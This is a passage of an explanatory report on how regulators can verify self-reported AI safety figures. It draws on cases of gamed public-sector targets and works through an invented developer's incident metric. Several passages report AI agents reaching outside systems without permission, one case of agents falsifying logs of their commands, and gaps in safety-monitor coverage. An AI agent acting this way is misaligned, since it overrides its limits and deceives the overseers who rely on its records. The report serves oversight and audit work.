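|---|---|---|---|
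| Internal consistency | Recalculates the rate from the counts and compares it with earlier reports | Arithmetic errors, missing cases, unexplained jumps | False data that add up |
| Outside evidence | Looks for incidents and independent test results that don't fit the figure | Tests that are too easy, harm the developer didn't count | Problems nobody outside has noticed |
| Underlying records | Reads a random sample of the stored requests and answers | Wrong grading, unjustified exclusions | Results the developer deleted or never stored |
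| Re-measurement | Repeats part of the test on the model | Invented or outdated results, a switch of model version | Dangers the test doesn't cover |
| Full audit | Examines the tests, systems, staff and decisions behind the figure | Pressure on testers, selective reporting, dangers nobody measured | Skilled deception, unless the auditor has very deep access |

The cheap checks help a regulator decide where to spend money on the expensive ones. But they are also the easiest to evade, since anyone who falsifies results can make the totals match. How far down the list of checks a regulator has to go depends largely on how much the people who produce the figure stand to lose if it is poor.

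### How figures change when jobs depend on them

From 1996, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only 40 percent. The government then made the target a key part of its published star ratings, and managers of badly rated services risked public shaming and dismissal. By the end of 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

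Bevan and Hood (2006) conclude in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that nobody knows how much of this kind of improvement was real. A government inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of responses declines fairly smoothly from one minute to the next, but in the corrected records it spiked at eight minutes and then dropped. This strongly suggests that staff had recorded responses that took eight to nine minutes as taking less than eight.

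Services could also improve their figures without altering a record. They decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10 percent in some services to over 50 percent in others. Some allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, which put more patients within eight minutes of an ambulance but made rural patients wait longer. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* adds that the first vehicle to arrive counted towards the target, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed to go to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment waited for a second vehicle, and the reported figures did not show that wait.

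The worst harm can fall on people the target doesn't cover. One English hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's incident forms show that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher. A developer that moves its best testers onto the one danger with a reported threshold could likewise neglect other dangers.

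The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, aimed to see patients within 14 days. Waiting times counted towards senior managers' awards and pay. In 2014, after a doctor alleged that veterans in Phoenix had died while waiting, the department's inspector general recalculated the waits of 226 new patients there. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) gives both the reported and the recalculated waits.

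| First primary care appointment, 226 veterans | VA's data | Inspector general's recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Waited more than 14 days | 43% | About 84% |

Griffin (2014), then acting inspector general, told the Senate in *Statement of Richard J. Griffin* how staff had produced the lower numbers. His office had interviewed 79 employees involved in scheduling. Thirty said they had entered the wrong date as the veteran's desired date, which made the wait appear to be zero days. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or had been told to, by rebooking the appointment for the same time and recording a later desired date.

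Other veterans had no recorded wait, because waits were counted only from when staff booked an appointment or put the veteran on the official electronic list. About 1,400 people were on that list in April 2014, but the inspector general at first found another 1,700 who were waiting and not on it, and eventually more than 3,500. A tracking report of newly enrolled veterans had 1,138 names with an average wait of 200 days, and only 53 of them were on the official list.

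The 226 cases came from completed appointments, so checking those cases alone could not have found people who hadn't had an appointment. Similarly, an AI regulator that samples only from a developer's results file will miss any tests left out of it. The regulator also needs a list of every test the developer ran, preferably from a source the testing team can't edit, such as computing-use records.

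In the veterans' case, the inspector general had already published 20 reports on waiting times and access to care since 2005. From 2011, hospital directors had to certify every year that they followed the scheduling rules, but a senior official waived the requirement in 2013. The final investigation covered the records of 3,409 patients and found clinically significant delays for 28 of them. Six of the 28 had died, though the investigators could not establish that the delays caused their deaths.

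### Signs that a figure needs a closer look

The English and American cases suggest what an official can look for without leaving the office:

- Results crowd just inside the target, with few just outside it.
- The figure improves sharply when penalties or bonuses begin, and nobody can name a change in practice that would explain it.
- Many cases have the best possible value, like the zero-day waits in Phoenix.
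- The share of excluded or reclassified cases changes suddenly, or varies widely between organisations that do similar work.
- Outsiders' experience doesn't improve along with the figure.
- Something similar that has no target gets worse.

All of these signs can have innocent causes. A hospital that hurries to treat patients just before a four-hour limit will also have a peak at four hours, even if its records are accurate. The signs justify checking the records, but an official who treats them as proof of misreporting will punish some organisations for working towards the target they were given.

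Bunching is also hard to detect in AI test results because developers report so few numbers. A regulator can plot thousands of ambulance journeys and see whether too many finish just within the target time, but it can't see a pattern in a single refusal rate of 95.2 percent against a target of 95. It can get more data by asking the developer for the result of every run of the test, including runs on earlier versions of the model.

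The number of test runs matters even if every result is genuine. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 94.5 percent, and the developer tests it on 1,000 new requests in each run. The model has roughly a 27 percent chance of reaching 95 percent in a single run by luck. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting at least 95 percent rises to about 79 percent. A regulator who knows there were five runs can ask for their average.

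### Comparing the figure with outside evidence

Patient surveys offered one of the best checks on the waiting times reported by English hospitals. According to official figures, hospitals dealt with 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 percent of patients in a national survey said this happened to them. Patients may misremember how long they waited, and those with a bad experience may be more likely to reply, but a 19-point gap is large enough to justify examining how hospitals decide when a wait starts and ends.

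A regulator can check reported pollution against physical measurements. American factories report their own toxic emissions to a public inventory, and the Environmental Protection Agency runs air monitors. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the two in 2006 and found that large reported drops in emissions did not always come with similar drops in the concentrations measured in the air. They also tested the reports against Benford's law, a pattern in many natural data sets where about 30 percent of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit the pattern, which suggests that some factories were not measuring carefully.

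A monitor picks up every nearby source, so a mismatch doesn't show which factory misreported. Benford's law works only for numbers that vary over a wide range, so it would be useless for refusal rates, which nearly all begin with a 9. Only the comparison with outside readings carries over to AI, where the readings would be independent tests and incident records.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, at least ten weeks after it happened. If OpenAI had been sending a regulator quarterly counts of security incidents involving its agents, its report for April to June could honestly have left this one out. The regulator would have found the error only by comparing the old count with later incident records.

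Regulators should keep their own dated list of incidents from every source and check it against the developer's figures for the period when each incident happened. If the figures omit an incident, the developer should restate the count. The developer should also report how long it took to discover each incident and how long it then took to notify anyone. If the delay is typically two months, a low count is weak evidence that the most recent quarter was safe, because some incidents may not have been counted yet.

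The regulator should draw on sources that are as varied as possible. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the federal regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came from one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added information to another 7 percent that others had also submitted. For AI, the other sources could include customers, victims, security researchers and the developer's own employees.

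The regulator can also use the two lists to estimate roughly how many incidents both missed. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year, outsiders report 20, and 8 are on both lists. The developer found 8 of the outsiders' 20, or 40 percent. If it found the same share of all incidents, its 40 are 40 percent of the total, which would be about 100. The true total is probably higher because serious incidents are more likely to reach both lists, which makes the developer's share look larger than it is.

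Wei and Heim warn that one reporting system rarely works well for both learning and punishment, since people stop volunteering information if they expect a fine. A regulator could use compulsory reports for penalties and run a separate confidential channel for learning.

### Reading the records and repeating the test

The regulator can check the developer's refusal rate by reading a random sample of 100 of its 9,800 reported refusals, which one official could do in a day. The true rate would be below the 95 percent target only if the developer had wrongly counted more than 300 of them, and in that case the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one error. A single error would be only weak evidence of a missed target, since a sample of 100 would often contain one even if only 1 percent of the refusals were wrongly counted, but it would be a reason to read several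 hundred more.

The official has to draw the sample herself, and the developer shouldn't know in advance which answers she will pick. The VA inspector general's teams visited hospitals unannounced to reduce the risk that staff would destroy evidence, alter data or coach one another. In 2002, English auditors spot-checked 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. An official who finds an error should therefore first ask how it happened.

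Repeating the test is the next step up because it doesn't depend on the developer's records. The regulator could choose 1,000 of the 10,000 requests at random and run them on the public product. If the model refused only 965, the gap of 1.5 points would be too large to explain by chance. The developer might attribute it to something like a filter change since the original test, which the regulator could check against the change log. Repeating the same test can't show whether the requests were too crude, so the regulator should add some of its own.

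Bevan and Hood recommend making checks on self-reported figures unpredictable. They compare the checks to speed cameras, because drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are on. A regulator can likewise publish its methods and the probability of a check without revealing what it will check.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Regulators often leave the deeper checks to private auditors, whom the audited company usually picks and pays. The best evidence on what happens when someone else picks and pays the auditor comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

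Plants with high pollution potential in Gujarat had to submit an annual audit. They paid auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, although taking and analysing the samples properly could cost around 40,000. Some auditors were presumably making up readings. Auditors who did this could lose their licence, but the regulator barely checked their work.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. For roughly half of them, chosen at random, the rules changed in four ways:

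- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors placed 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the permitted level for airborne particles, while the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit, and the engineers found 59 percent. The difference between the two sets of readings rules out the innocent explanation that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply.

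Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the change came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. More accurate figures seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

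The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. Two years is also a short time, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

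Parts of this would be harder in AI. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading with a standard instrument, but two competent testers may get different refusal rates because their attacks differ. A regulator that pays auditors for accuracy would first have to settle the metric's definition. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors, and Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms in each year of the experiment. But an AI regulator could introduce central payment and surprise re-tests with only a few auditors.

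### Matching inspections to results

No regulator can re-measure everything, so it needs a rule for where to check more closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the Reactor Oversight Process for this since 2000. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) reports that plant owners submit nearly two dozen performance indicators every quarter. One is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. The metrics are prescribed, but the plants compile the data themselves and the NRC validates it.

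Inspectors also make their own findings. The NRC grades a finding green if its safety significance is very low, white if it is low to moderate, yellow if it is substantial and red if it is high. The NRC uses the indicators and findings together to place each reactor in one of five columns of an "action matrix". Reactors in column 1 get only the baseline inspections. The regional office adds scrutiny for reactors in columns 2 and 3, and the agency's headquarters becomes involved for those in columns 4 and 5.

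A plant with good numbers therefore gets fewer inspections, which gives its owner a reason to make the numbers look better than they are. The baseline inspections limit this incentive because every plant has them, whatever its indicators. But they can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's indicators had been green, and none of them measured corrosion of the lid.

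The agency is now cutting baseline inspections. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the reduction in inspection hours at 38 percent, counting changes from 2025, a March 2026 vote and proposals for security inspections. It gives better industry performance, new technology, and directions from Congress and the president as reasons. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the agency eliminated five inspection procedures that had identified few problems and moved their important requirements into others.

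An inspection procedure may find few problems because it is useless, or because plants fix what they know inspectors will look at. The number of past findings doesn't show which explanation is right. NRC staff plan to assess the combined effect of the changes by December 2028. Until then, the agency will rely more on indicators that the plants compile, with less inspection to check them.

An AI regulator could copy the basic design of the nuclear model by re-testing every developer unannounced at least once a year. It would add re-tests when a result differed from the reported figure by more than chance would explain, or when an incident contradicted the figure. But because the accuracy of reported figures is in doubt, the regulator should improve on that model by granting lighter inspection only when its own measurements repeatedly match a developer's reports, however good the reported figures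 are.

### How far AI audits have got

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess mainly particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
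| 2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help an official interpret a clean audit of the 98 percent refusal rate. At level 1, a clean audit means roughly that the figure fits what the developer showed the auditor. It is poor evidence that the developer didn't hide a worse result, and no audit available today could rule out a hidden result. The auditor should therefore print the level beside the conclusion.

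Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own metrics rather than only validate those a company has selected. An auditor who confirms a badly chosen figure makes it more persuasive but no more useful. They want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, since a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from the plan, but it also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke those organisations' accreditation.

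The laws have done little in practice so far. Illinois' annual audits don't begin until 2028. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, Illinois will have the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Large audit firms with a reputation to lose may resist pressure better than the small ones did there. The state could reduce the risk by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on developers. Each assignment should probably last several years, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer's systems work.

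California has taken up the idea of a public registry of AI auditors. A registry would make auditors easier to find and could help the state keep out those with a record of misconduct. But being registered wouldn't show that an auditor is skilled, so the state would still need to re-check a sample of the auditors' work.

Embedded evaluators are a faster route because they don't require a law. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI made the same pledge. An evaluator on site every week could notice a discarded test run or a tester under pressure, which a yearly visitor would probably miss. The closest precedent is the nuclear agency's resident inspectors, who work at the plants but answer to the government.

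The evaluators would be at AI companies by invitation, since neither pledge creates a legal duty. A company that can end the arrangement has some influence over what the evaluators say. People who work closely with a company may also come to share its views. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating the evaluators regularly would help, as would giving them the right to take concerns directly to the regulator without the company's permission.

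### Cost and secrecy

For audits of the largest developers, skilled people are scarcer than money. Even a $2 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue only 0.4 percent of that revenue. But a regulator with few experts will do audits badly if it tries to audit every figure. It should run simple checks on every figure, re-measure a random sample, and save full audits for figures that have failed a simpler check or are used to decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe to release.

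Secrecy is harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Software could also summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share, but the auditor would then have to verify the software. The regulator and the company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one.

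A company can easily redact too much, so every auditor should have the right to disclose redactions, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic, and to state which records the company refused to show. The regulator should treat any figure that depends on those records as unverified.

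## A report entry worked through with numbers

Larkmoor is an invented AI developer, and all its figures below are invented too. Its staff use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and every three months the company sends California a summary of the risks from this internal use.

One of Larkmoor's metrics is the number of unauthorised external actions per 10,000 agent sessions, with a target of below 5. These are cases where an agent uses a system outside the company without permission, such as by logging in to another firm's server with a password it found in a file. Larkmoor's first draft of the entry is one line: "4.5, down from 7.0; target met."

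Larkmoor calculated both numbers correctly, but the 4.5 leaves out every action its monitor missed. It also leaves out blocked attempts, which the 7.0 includes.

### Estimating what the monitor missed

Larkmoor's agents ran 2,000,000 sessions from July to September. The monitor, an AI model that reads the session logs, flagged 6,000 of them. Reviewers read all 6,000 and confirmed an unauthorised external action in 900, a rate of 4.5 per 10,000 sessions run.

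That figure is the true rate only if the monitor caught everything. A rate below 5 means fewer than 1,000 events, so Larkmoor met its target only if the monitor caught more than 90 percent of the events. Monitors often do worse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites a METR study in which monitors had an average catch rate of 52 percent, or 80 percent when they could also read the agents' reasoning. At 80 percent, Larkmoor's 900 confirmed events would imply 1,125 in total, a rate of 5.6.

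Larkmoor can estimate its own monitor's misses by having people read a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag. Reviewers read 10,000 of the 1,994,000 unflagged sessions and found 2 more events. If the rest are like the sample, the monitor missed about 399:

missed events = unflagged sessions × (events found / sessions sampled) = 1,994,000 × 2 / 10,000 ≈ 399

Adding these to the 900 gives about 1,299 events, or 6.5 per 10,000 sessions. The monitor caught roughly 69 percent of them.

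Lawyers use the same method when software searches a large collection of documents for the ones they must hand over in a lawsuit. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines "elusion" as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Larkmoor's estimated elusion is 0.02 percent. Because the definition covers everything unreviewed, Larkmoor has to draw its sample from every session that no person read, including any that the monitor flagged but software discarded before anyone saw them.

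The estimate is rough because it rests on only two events. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, a table for counts of rare events, gives exact 95 percent limits of 0.24 and 7.22 for a count of 2. If samples like this one contained 0.24 events on average, only 2.5 percent would contain 2 or more, and if they contained 7.22 on average, only 2.5 percent would contain 2 or fewer. Scaled up to all the unflagged sessions, the limits are 48 and 1,440 missed events, which puts Larkmoor's rate between 4.7 and 11.7.

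The "plus or minus" formula, based on the normal distribution, would give a range of 3.7 to 9.3. The lower figure is impossible because reviewers have already confirmed 4.5. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) found that normal approximations are often unreliable for this kind of estimate.

Larkmoor therefore can't claim that it met the target. The sample doesn't quite prove that it missed, because the interval starts just below 5. But if the true rate were exactly 5, a sample of 10,000 would contain two or more events only about 9 percent of the time, so a miss is much more likely.

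### How many sessions to read

Larkmoor's sample was too small to show success, whatever the reviewers found. Even if they had found no events in the 10,000 sessions, the upper limit would have been 736 missed events and a rate of 8.2. Larkmoor would have needed about 74,000 sessions with no events to show that the rate was below 5.

A smaller sample would probably have made the company look better. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own work have a perverse incentive to sample less, because a smaller sample is less likely to reveal what they missed. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises the samples of 385 and 2,400 that are common in legal searches, which may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee that the search succeeded. At Larkmoor's estimated elusion, a sample of 385 would have a 93 percent chance of containing no events, and a sample of 2,400 a 62 percent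 chance. If the sample had contained none, Larkmoor could have reported 4.5 and truthfully added that a random check had found no missed events.

If reviewers read 100,000 sessions and found events at the same rate, they would find about 20, and the interval would narrow to between 5.7 and 7.6. That would settle the question, but reading the extra 90,000 sessions at five minutes each would take 7,500 hours. AI could do a first reading, but it may be expensive or unreliable. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, used AI agents to help investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the analysis covered roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries and cost about $400,000, and they describe the agents as often unreliable.

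Larkmoor could instead have its reviewers concentrate on the unflagged sessions with the highest suspicion scores. They would find more events per hour but learn little about the other unflagged sessions. If 1.9 million sessions had low scores and reviewers found nothing in 10,000 of them, the 1.9 million could still contain about 700 events.

### Correcting the trend

In July, Larkmoor stopped counting attempts that a safeguard had blocked. In the previous quarter, its agents ran 1,500,000 sessions and reviewers confirmed 1,050 attempts. Safeguards blocked 405 of them, and the other 645 succeeded. In the new quarter, safeguards blocked 560 attempts and 900 succeeded.

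| Per 10,000 sessions | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition: all confirmed attempts | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| New definition: confirmed actions that succeeded | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| New definition, with estimated missed actions | Not measured | 6.5 |

The apparent fall of 36 percent was really a rise of about 5 percent. A rise that small could easily be chance, so Larkmoor should report that the rate didn't improve. It also can't compare the 6.5 with the 4.3, because nobody sampled the earlier quarter's unflagged sessions. If Larkmoor still has those logs, its reviewers could sample them now.

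One argument for the new definition is that a blocked attempt harms nobody outside the company, but it still shows that an agent tried. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to report attempted unauthorised actions too, with a low threshold for inclusion, so that regulators see early warning signs. Larkmoor should keep a separate count of blocked attempts.

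A narrower definition can also weaken a target without changing its number. About 61 percent of the earlier quarter's attempts succeeded, so a limit of 5 attempts was about as strict as a limit of 3.1 successful actions. Larkmoor set its target of 5 after adopting the new definition, and it should report when it set the target so that an official can check the order of events.

### The finished entry

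| Field | Larkmoor's entry for July–September |
|---|---|
| Result | We estimate 6.5 unauthorised external actions per 10,000 sessions (95% interval 4.7 to 11.7). This includes 900 confirmed events and about 399 that we estimate our monitor missed, in 2,000,000 sessions. We probably missed the target. |
| Target | Below 5. We set it on July 2, under the current definition and before we had seen any of this quarter's results. |
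| Goal | Our internal agents cause no serious harm to people or organisations outside the company. |
| Definition | A session counts if an agent succeeds in using a system outside our network without permission from its task or our staff. A session is one task, including the work of any subagents, and counts once however many actions it contains. We exclude blocked attempts and 30,000 cybersecurity test sessions that the monitor did not cover. |
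| Accountable executive | Margaret Pell, chief technology officer, who can suspend the agents' internet access. The monitoring team, which does not report to her, produced the figure. |
| Data quality | The data come from session logs. Reviewers read all 6,000 flagged sessions and a random 10,000 of the 1,994,000 that nobody had read. We need to know whether the rate is above or below 5, and this sample was too small to be sure. We have not measured how many events the reviewers miss, so the true rate may be higher. We added estimated missed events to the count and will enlarge the sample. |
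| Context | Sessions rose by a third and confirmed events by 40%. Safeguards blocked 560 more attempts, up from 405. In 360 of the 900 confirmed events, an agent reached outside systems through our software download service. We know of no comparable figure from another developer. |
| Changes | We stopped counting blocked attempts on July 1. Confirmed rates were 4.3 last quarter and 4.5 this quarter under the new definition, and 7.0 and 7.3 under the old one. |
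| Next action | Pell will close the download route by November 15. If missed events follow the same pattern, this should cut the rate to about 3.9. The monitoring team will cover cybersecurity tests by November 1 and read 90,000 more of this quarter's unflagged sessions by December 15. |

The forecast of 3.9 assumes that the download service accounts for 40 percent of the missed events as well as the confirmed ones. If all the missed events took other routes, the rate would fall only to 4.7, so a later result of 6 would cast doubt on Larkmoor's explanation either way.

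### Severity and hidden events

An agent that posts a coding question on a public forum adds as much to the rate as one that breaks into a hospital's computers. In real cybersecurity tests at Anthropic, models that were supposed to be isolated had live internet access and compromised the systems of three organisations. Three more sessions like that would raise Larkmoor's rate by 0.015, which is too small to show after rounding.

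Larkmoor should therefore add a count for each level of severity and describe the worst events individually. OpenAI already grades its alerts by severity. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and no real conversation set off the highest level of alert. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is reassuring, but employees are most likely to report what is easy to notice, and a count of alerts leaves out any severe action the monitor missed.

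Larkmoor's estimate also assumes that its reviewers recognise every event they read. If they recognise only 80 percent, both the 900 and the 2 are too low, and the true rate is about 8.1. Larkmoor could measure how many events its reviewers recognise by mixing staged events into the sessions they read. Real developers have similar gaps. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring.

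Even a perfect reviewer can't find an event that isn't in the log. METR and Redwood estimated that about 10 percent of agent activity in the Hugging Face case was missing from the transcripts. The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their commands, and the investigators found such techniques in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed. A larger sample of Larkmoor's logs would narrow the interval, but the figure would still be too low.

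### What the official should ask

Charnock and colleagues list records that outside evaluators could examine at a developer. An official could request many of the same records before deciding whether to visit. The table adapts some of them to Larkmoor's entry.

| Question | Record to request | Answer that would justify an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Which sessions did the monitor not cover, and what could those agents reach? | Coverage figures; the rules that assign sessions to monitors | Larkmoor can't count its sessions without relying on the monitor, or the uncovered agents had internet access |
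| How many flags did software discard before a person saw them? | Counts at each stage of review | Larkmoor left the discarded flags out of both the 6,000 and the sampled group |
| How did you choose the 10,000 sessions? | The sampling code and a log of every sample drawn | The team drew several samples and reported one |
| When did you set the target? | The dated decision | Larkmoor set it after seeing results, or before it dropped blocked attempts |
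| What were the five worst events, and how soon did a person respond? | Incident logs | An outsider suffered harm and Larkmoor didn't tell them, or serious flags waited for weeks |
| Do the logs match the network's own records? | Outgoing connections for a random set of sessions | The network recorded connections that are missing from the logs |
| What would you do if the true rate were 11.7? | Minutes of Pell's last review | Pell can't name anything she would change |

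The question about coverage is especially important because a small gap can contain the worst events. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of traffic, yet the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A METR employee who spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitors found that they didn't cover subagents, the helpers an agent starts to do part of its work. Larkmoor's 30,000 uncovered sessions are only 1.5 percent of the total, but if one in 100 contained an unauthorised action, the overall rate would rise from 6.5 to about 7.9.

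A team might draw a second sample only because the first contained corrupted files, and the log of samples should show that. If Larkmoor can answer every question, the official can reasonably check in November that Pell has closed the download route and wait until December for the larger sample. Connections missing from the logs would justify an immediate inspection, because Larkmoor took both the 900 and the 2 from those logs.
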